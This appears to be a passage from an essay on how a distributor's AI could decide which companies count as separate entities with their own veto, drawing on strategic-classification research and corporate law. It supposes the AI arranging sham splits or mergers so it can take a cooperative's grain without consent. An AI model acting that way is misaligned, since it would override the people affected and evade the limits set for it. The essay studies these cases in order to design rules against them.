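Jury also has to know what faking costs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for simple costs, as when every position has a price and Contestant pays the difference to move up. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that such costs make it free to move in at least one direction between any two positions. That is unrealistic for companies, which have to spend money both to merge and to separate again. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard, so there is almost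 certainly no fast method that works in every case. But their method beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network even with inaccurate cost estimates, so a rough idea of the costs may be enough.

### Looking separate and being separate

A company that hires staff to pass a test may really become more independent, whereas every change discussed so far has been fake. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish *gaming*, which changes the decision but not the underlying truth, from *improvement*, which changes both. Suppose an employer favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who respond by contributing will improve if contributing makes people better programmers, but not if good programmers merely happen to contribute more.

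The same question applies to every sign of a separate company. Appointing a manager who can overrule the members' meeting makes the grain company independent. Opening a bank account for it doesn't, although independent companies usually have their own. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. They also show that a rule based on a symptom can produce real improvement if changing the symptom and its cause together is easier than faking the symptom alone.

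Jury should raise the threshold less when people can really improve. For a single measure, Shrivastava and colleagues show that the best threshold lies between the original and the fully raised one, provided that a higher score always makes someone more likely to qualify.

Combining tests can also make honesty the better option. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) uses the example of a student graded on an exam and homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds three marks to the exam, an hour of copying adds three to the homework, and an hour of studying adds two to each. If only one of the two counts, the student gains more by cheating or copying on it than by studying. If both count equally, an hour of studying earns four marks, while an hour of cheating or copying earns three.

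To match an hour of studying, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. If cheating and copying each earned five marks an hour, the student would need only 24 minutes of each. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in this second case, no grading scheme that rewards higher marks can get the student to study at all. Whenever any such scheme works, a weighted sum of the marks works too.

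Suppose it costs the bakers 90 sacks to make the grain company really independent, 60 to forge minutes of separate meetings and 60 to forge separate accounts. If the AI checks only one of these records, the bakers will forge it. If it checks both, forging costs 120, so they will make the company independent, and the AI will be right to count it separately. But software that produced convincing minutes and accounts for five sacks each would make forgery cheaper again. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) reports a similar finding from earlier research, that a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving is more cost-efficient than every way of gaming the rule.

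Even when entities are really separate, treating them separately doesn't always serve a rule's purpose. If the bakers hand two companies to new managers, three vetoes may be fair. But if an AI developer breaks up into three independent companies that train one dangerous model in turn, the model is just as dangerous. A designer therefore has to decide what the rule is for before deciding which changes count as gaming.

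### Nine tests compared

The tables below compare nine tests that a developer could give an AI. The ratings are judgements based on court cases, theorems and worked examples, not measurements. They apply to an AI that has only the records it could realistically get. "Good" means paperwork alone won't change the AI's decision, "mixed" means the test catches some forms of manipulation, and "poor" means manipulation usually works.

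| Test | Splitting | Merging | Nesting | Asset transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Ownership percentage | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Mixed |
| Actual control | Good | Poor | Mixed | Mixed |
| Attribution to persons | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
| Proportional protection | Good | Good | Mixed | Poor |
| Information flow | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Shared goals | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
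| Continuity of assets and activity | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Good |
| Purpose of the restructuring | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

| Test | Cheapest way round it | Information it needs | Whom it wrongly groups | Whom it wrongly separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Register a new company | The company register | Rivals who share a joint company | Sister companies with one owner |
| Ownership percentage | Cut a stake to just below the limit | Shareholdings through every layer | Unrelated firms with the same passive investor | Firms that a 49% owner runs |
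| Actual control | Appoint a director who takes unwritten orders | Contracts, votes and past decisions | A small supplier and its dominant customer | Allies who cooperate without orders |
| Attribution to persons | Recruit people who lend their names | Every human owner or member | One person's unrelated businesses | A family that pools everything |
| Proportional protection | Overstate what you own | The value of every asset | Nobody | Nobody, but the poor get the least protection |
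| Information flow | Add random choices, or copy data between records | Long records, preferably internal ones | Strangers who follow the same forecast | Partners who coordinate only on rare occasions |
| Shared goals | Hide the goal | What each party wants | Strangers who support the same cause | Secret allies |
| Continuity of assets and activity | Sell for cash and buy new equipment | The history of premises, vehicles and staff | Innocent buyers of a failed firm's lorries | An old owner with new equipment |
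| Purpose of the restructuring | Write an innocent reason in the minutes | Motives, timing and internal documents | Honest firms that reorganised at a bad moment | Schemers with good lawyers |

Actual control works well against splitting but badly against merging, because it counts entities by who is in charge. An AI using this test will count three companies under one members' meeting as one. When the distributor buys the co-op and takes charge of it, the AI will also correctly count one firm, and the bakers will lose their veto. Attribution to persons avoids this problem because a merger doesn't reduce the number of people. However, it can be manipulated by recruiting more people, as when American farms added supposed managers to collect more payments.

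Proportional protection is the only formula that resists both splitting and merging, but it works better for grain than for consent, because a single veto is hard to divide. It does not stop the distributor from moving its assets to another company to avoid a penalty it already owes. It also does not cover the van that a baker owns privately, unless the rule includes people's own property.

Most of the tests struggle with nesting because a willing host can claim a hidden asset as its own. Following the asset works better, because stolen grain is still stolen when it is in the co-op's store, but somebody has to be able to trace it. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire argue similarly about business history in *Evolution of Organizations* that a separate company works only if its creditors and owners can tell in practice which assets belong to it.

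Information flow is a poor test whenever someone is trying to fool the AI, though it is still useful as an alarm when it shows strong dependence between two companies. Purpose is also more useful as supporting evidence than as a test, since suspicious timing can justify a closer look but rarely proves a motive.

An AI needs to know who must consent, how much protection each party gets and who owes compensation. It can use a different test of what counts as one entity for each question, because the best test may differ.

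### The case for leaving companies separate

An AI that treated companies as one entity at every hint of a connection would also cause problems. Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, argue that the essential job of the law on companies and other organisations is to divide assets into separate pools for separate creditors. Limited liability protects the owners' personal assets from the company's creditors. They think it matters more that the company's creditors can claim its assets before the owners' personal creditors can, which private contracts couldn't practicably achieve. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) describes their theory as dominant among scholars of business law.

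The main example is a firm that owns both hotels and oil fields. A supplier of hotel linen can judge whether the hotels are doing well, but knows little about oil. If the hotels are a separate company, a disaster in the oil fields will hardly affect that company's ability to pay for the linen, so the supplier can offer better terms. The advantage is larger when a company has many owners. If its assets were not kept separate from theirs, anyone lending to it would have to keep track of every owner's personal debts and the other businesses they had invested in.

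Hansmann and Kraakman concede that dividing assets into smaller pools makes bankruptcy more common, and that a parent may drain a failing subsidiary before its creditors can act. Legal remedies include minimum capital requirements, the reversal of fraudulent transfers, and *veil-piercing*, in which a court makes owners pay a company's debts. All of these are imperfect and cost money to run. Separation is more likely to be worthwhile when the businesses are very different, so the bakers have a decent case for keeping their grain store apart from ovens that might catch fire.

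However, this argument is mainly about debts. In the hotel example, the same board controls both businesses whether or not they are separate companies. An AI could therefore give the bakers' three companies a single shared veto, while still protecting the grain company's lenders from the oven company's debts.

The argument is also weaker when the creditor is a victim. Hansmann and Kraakman are writing about people who have contracts with a company and can adjust their terms. *Managing risk in corporate groups* (Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi, 2023) gives the contrasting example of a person run over by a bus that belongs to a subsidiary with hardly any money. The victim never agreed to the risk and got nothing in return for it. If the AI has wrongly taken grain, the bakers are in a similar position, so it should be harder for a group to use separate companies to avoid liability.

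In *External and Internal Asset Partitioning*, Hansmann and Squire (2016) argue that separation within a corporate group generally deserves less respect. They find that separating a parent from its subsidiaries brings fewer benefits than separating a firm from its investors, and often costs more. They think courts should be readier to disregard the separation within a group if some favoured creditors already have guarantees from other companies in it. Westbrook, in *Transparency in Corporate Groups*, complains that scholars often mention how opaque these groups are but do little about it. *Entity Partitioning and Tailored Bankruptcy* (2013), however, warns that courts blur the lines between companies to keep a business together, which may undermine useful arrangements.

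There is some evidence that corporate groups have fewer subsidiaries where courts more readily make a group pay for one member's debts. Belenzon and colleagues studied 931,018 groups in 16 countries and scored each country's courts from 0 to 5 on this readiness. Britain scored lowest, at 1.3, and Germany highest, at 3.93. Moving from the British score to the German one is associated with 16% fewer subsidiaries, after controlling for group size and differences between countries. The pattern is stronger in riskier industries. After the BP oil spill of 2010, groups created more new companies in oil and gas than in other industries, especially where courts were reluctant to make the whole group pay.

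Belenzon and colleagues acknowledge that their results are largely correlational. If the effect is real, grouping companies discourages some splitting but not most of it, probably because most subsidiaries exist for other reasons. Groups in countries like Britain also invested more and grew faster, though they were more likely to suffer very large drops in revenue.

They also found that headquarters gave subsidiaries more independence in countries where the rest of the group was less likely to pay for a subsidiary's mistakes. This complicates a test of control, because an AI's rule can affect how much control headquarters exercises. If the rule makes a whole group pay for each member's mistakes, headquarters has a reason to supervise its subsidiaries more closely, and the companies may become more like the single entity that the rule treats them as.

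### Fees, deposits and waiting periods

The simplest way for a designer to discourage new entities without deciding which ones are real is to charge for them. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) considers this for websites where people can easily change their names. A fee for each name wastes nothing in itself, because someone else receives the money, whereas a deliberately slow registration process wastes everyone's time. But a fee also drives away honest people with little to gain, as the town's registration fee would.

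A refundable deposit is less of a burden on honest companies. Suppose a sham company costs one sack to set up, earns the bakers 100, and has a 50% chance of being exposed by inspectors and losing its deposit. If the bakers keep the 100 sacks either way, the deposit has to be more than 198 sacks to make the sham unprofitable. An honest company gets its deposit back, but needs to have enough sacks to put it up. The co-op has only 100 sacks, while a merchant with 1,000 could put up five deposits at once.

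The alternative is to make newcomers wait. In Friedman and Resnick's model, pairs of strangers choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cheat gets 2 and the victim gets −1. A player who cheats a cooperative partner therefore gains 1, and can then escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. To prevent this, established players can treat newcomers badly. If a newcomer cooperates and the established player doesn't, the newcomer gets −1 instead of 1, so starting again lowers a player's payoff by 2. As long as players have at least an even chance of staying for another round, cheating brings no net gain.

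Distrusting all newcomers is unfair to honest ones, but Friedman and Resnick prove that it is hard to avoid. If players can freely take new names and sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation in a large group than distrusting all newcomers does. They describe an online support group for parents of premature babies in which a girl who said she was 15 deceived the members for months. Afterwards, some parents stopped posting, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

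Their remedy is to give each person one anonymous name for life in each community, which anticipates today's personhood credentials. That doesn't work directly for companies, because one person can have good reasons to found several. Kurz (2026), in *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, suggests treating a company's identity as no better established than that of the people accountable for it, and requiring that they have valid authority to act for it. Kurz would also match the amount of checking to what someone wants to do, instead of checking everyone thoroughly at registration. The distributor's AI could ignore a thousand dormant companies until one of them claimed a veto over 100 sacks, and then ask which human was behind it.

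A waiting period on its own does little against a patient owner. If a registered company costs one sack a year to keep, the bakers could register fifty now and have fifty vetoes next year. A waiting period works much better if each company must show throughout the year that it runs itself, because the bakers then have to pay for a year of separate management. Repeated checks may help even when faking is easier than improving at any one moment. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) finds that a system of promotion and relegation can encourage real improvement in the long run, even without a more efficient way to improve.

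A waiting period can also protect an existing veto. If the bakers' veto lasts for a year after the distributor buys the co-op, a quick purchase doesn't get the AI the grain right away. Unlike a rule that preserves only earlier refusals, the waiting period also covers requests the distributor makes after the purchase.

### Judging an act by the entities that existed before it

A designer could go further and tell the AI to judge its acts by the entities that existed before it acted. If the AI plans to merge the co-op with the distributor and then take the grain, it still needs the co-op's consent, because the co-op existed when the plan began. The merger therefore gains the AI nothing, whatever the merger's purpose. This rule resembles the inaction baseline for impact penalties, but it fixes only the list of entities, not the rest of the world.

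The date of the list matters because an AI that made a new list before every act could arrange the merger on Monday and take the grain on Tuesday, treating them as unrelated acts. A list made when the distributor switched the AI on would soon be badly out of date. Three cases show where a frozen list works and where it fails.

One of the bakers has a baby in March, but the list dates from January. An AI that followed the list strictly could harm the baby without breaking its rule, which is unacceptable, so new human beings have to join the list immediately. This is safe for humans because nobody will have a baby just to gain an advantage in the dispute over flour. It is less safe for digital minds that can copy themselves, though the AI could protect every copy from harm without giving each one a full vote.

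Suppose two village bakeries genuinely merge in March because one of the owners wants to retire. The January list still has two bakeries, so the AI has to ask the retired owner about grain he no longer owns. He could refuse, demand payment or be impossible to find. Freezing the list permanently would give a veto to someone with nothing at stake, so there must be a way to remove old entities from it. The retired owner could sign a statement when he sells, or his veto could expire after a year.

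In a sham split, the AI sets up a new company with one compliant director, gets the co-op's manager to transfer the grain store to it, and asks the director for consent. The frozen list handles this well, because the members' meeting still has to agree. But if the bakers had split the co-op in December to get three vetoes, the January list would contain three companies and the AI would accept them all. Because the frozen list preserves any manipulation that came before it, the AI also needs a test of control.

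The hardest part is deciding what the AI caused. Suppose it negotiates such low flour prices for the distributor's shops that the co-op can't compete and closes. The closure removes a veto, even though the AI didn't dissolve the co-op. One could presume that the AI caused any change that made its task easier unless the distributor proves otherwise, similar to the presumption in California's employment test.

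### A rule for the distributor's AI

The combination below is a suggestion that no experiment has tested. Each part includes a note on whether it comes from an existing law or proposal, or only from reasoning about the bakers' example.

1. The AI counts people as they are today and organisations as they were a year ago. *(Reasoning.)*
2. If the AI, its subagents or the distributor caused a change, the change doesn't remove anyone's veto, however long ago it happened, unless the people who held the veto agree. *(Reasoning, with the burden of proof borrowed from California's employment test.)*
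3. Companies that answer to the same decision-maker share one veto. *(Borrowed from US antitrust law.)*
4. The people who would suffer a harm must consent to it themselves, even if they work for a company that has already agreed. *(Reasoning, by analogy with patients in a misused hospital.)*
5. A duty to return grain follows the grain, and a duty to pay compensation follows the business. *(The first half is reasoning, and the second comes from Germany's law on successor liability.)*
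6. The more the AI wants to take, the more evidence it needs, and someone independent of the distributor settles doubtful cases. *(The first half follows Kurz, and the second is reasoning.)*

Suppose the bakers divide the co-op into three companies. For the first year, the AI treats them as the old co-op. After that, it checks who makes the decisions, finds that one members' meeting decides for all three, and still counts one veto. If real independence costs 150 sacks and an extra veto is worth 100, the bakers have no reason to make the companies independent. The companies share a veto but not their debts, so lenders to the grain company are still protected from the oven company's debts.

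If the distributor buys the co-op, the AI still has to ask the forty bakers before moving their old grain store. An honest buyer can ask them to give up this veto as part of the sale. That raises the price, but the bakers know what they are selling. Even then, the distributor can't consent on their behalf to ovens that might burn them.

When the manager reclassifies 25 bakers as outside suppliers, last year's list still has forty members, so selling the grain store still takes 21 votes. If he did it to help the distributor, the second rule keeps them on the list after the year ends. If the distributor owes the co-op 100 sacks and moves its lorries and stores to a sister company, the sister company owes them too.

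Relying on last year's list also disadvantages honest newcomers. A food charity that opened three months ago isn't on it, so the charity has no veto of its own. The AI would have to treat its food as belonging jointly to its founders and ask them instead. That is workable for a small charity, but awkward for one with a hundred founders who disagree.

A patient opponent could still get around these rules. Suppose a rival who wants the co-op to sell its grain store persuades 41 friends to join, and they wait a year. They can then outvote the forty bakers and approve the sale. The second rule doesn't apply, because neither the AI nor the distributor was involved. The co-op could admit only people who bake, but somebody would have to check that the new members were actually baking.
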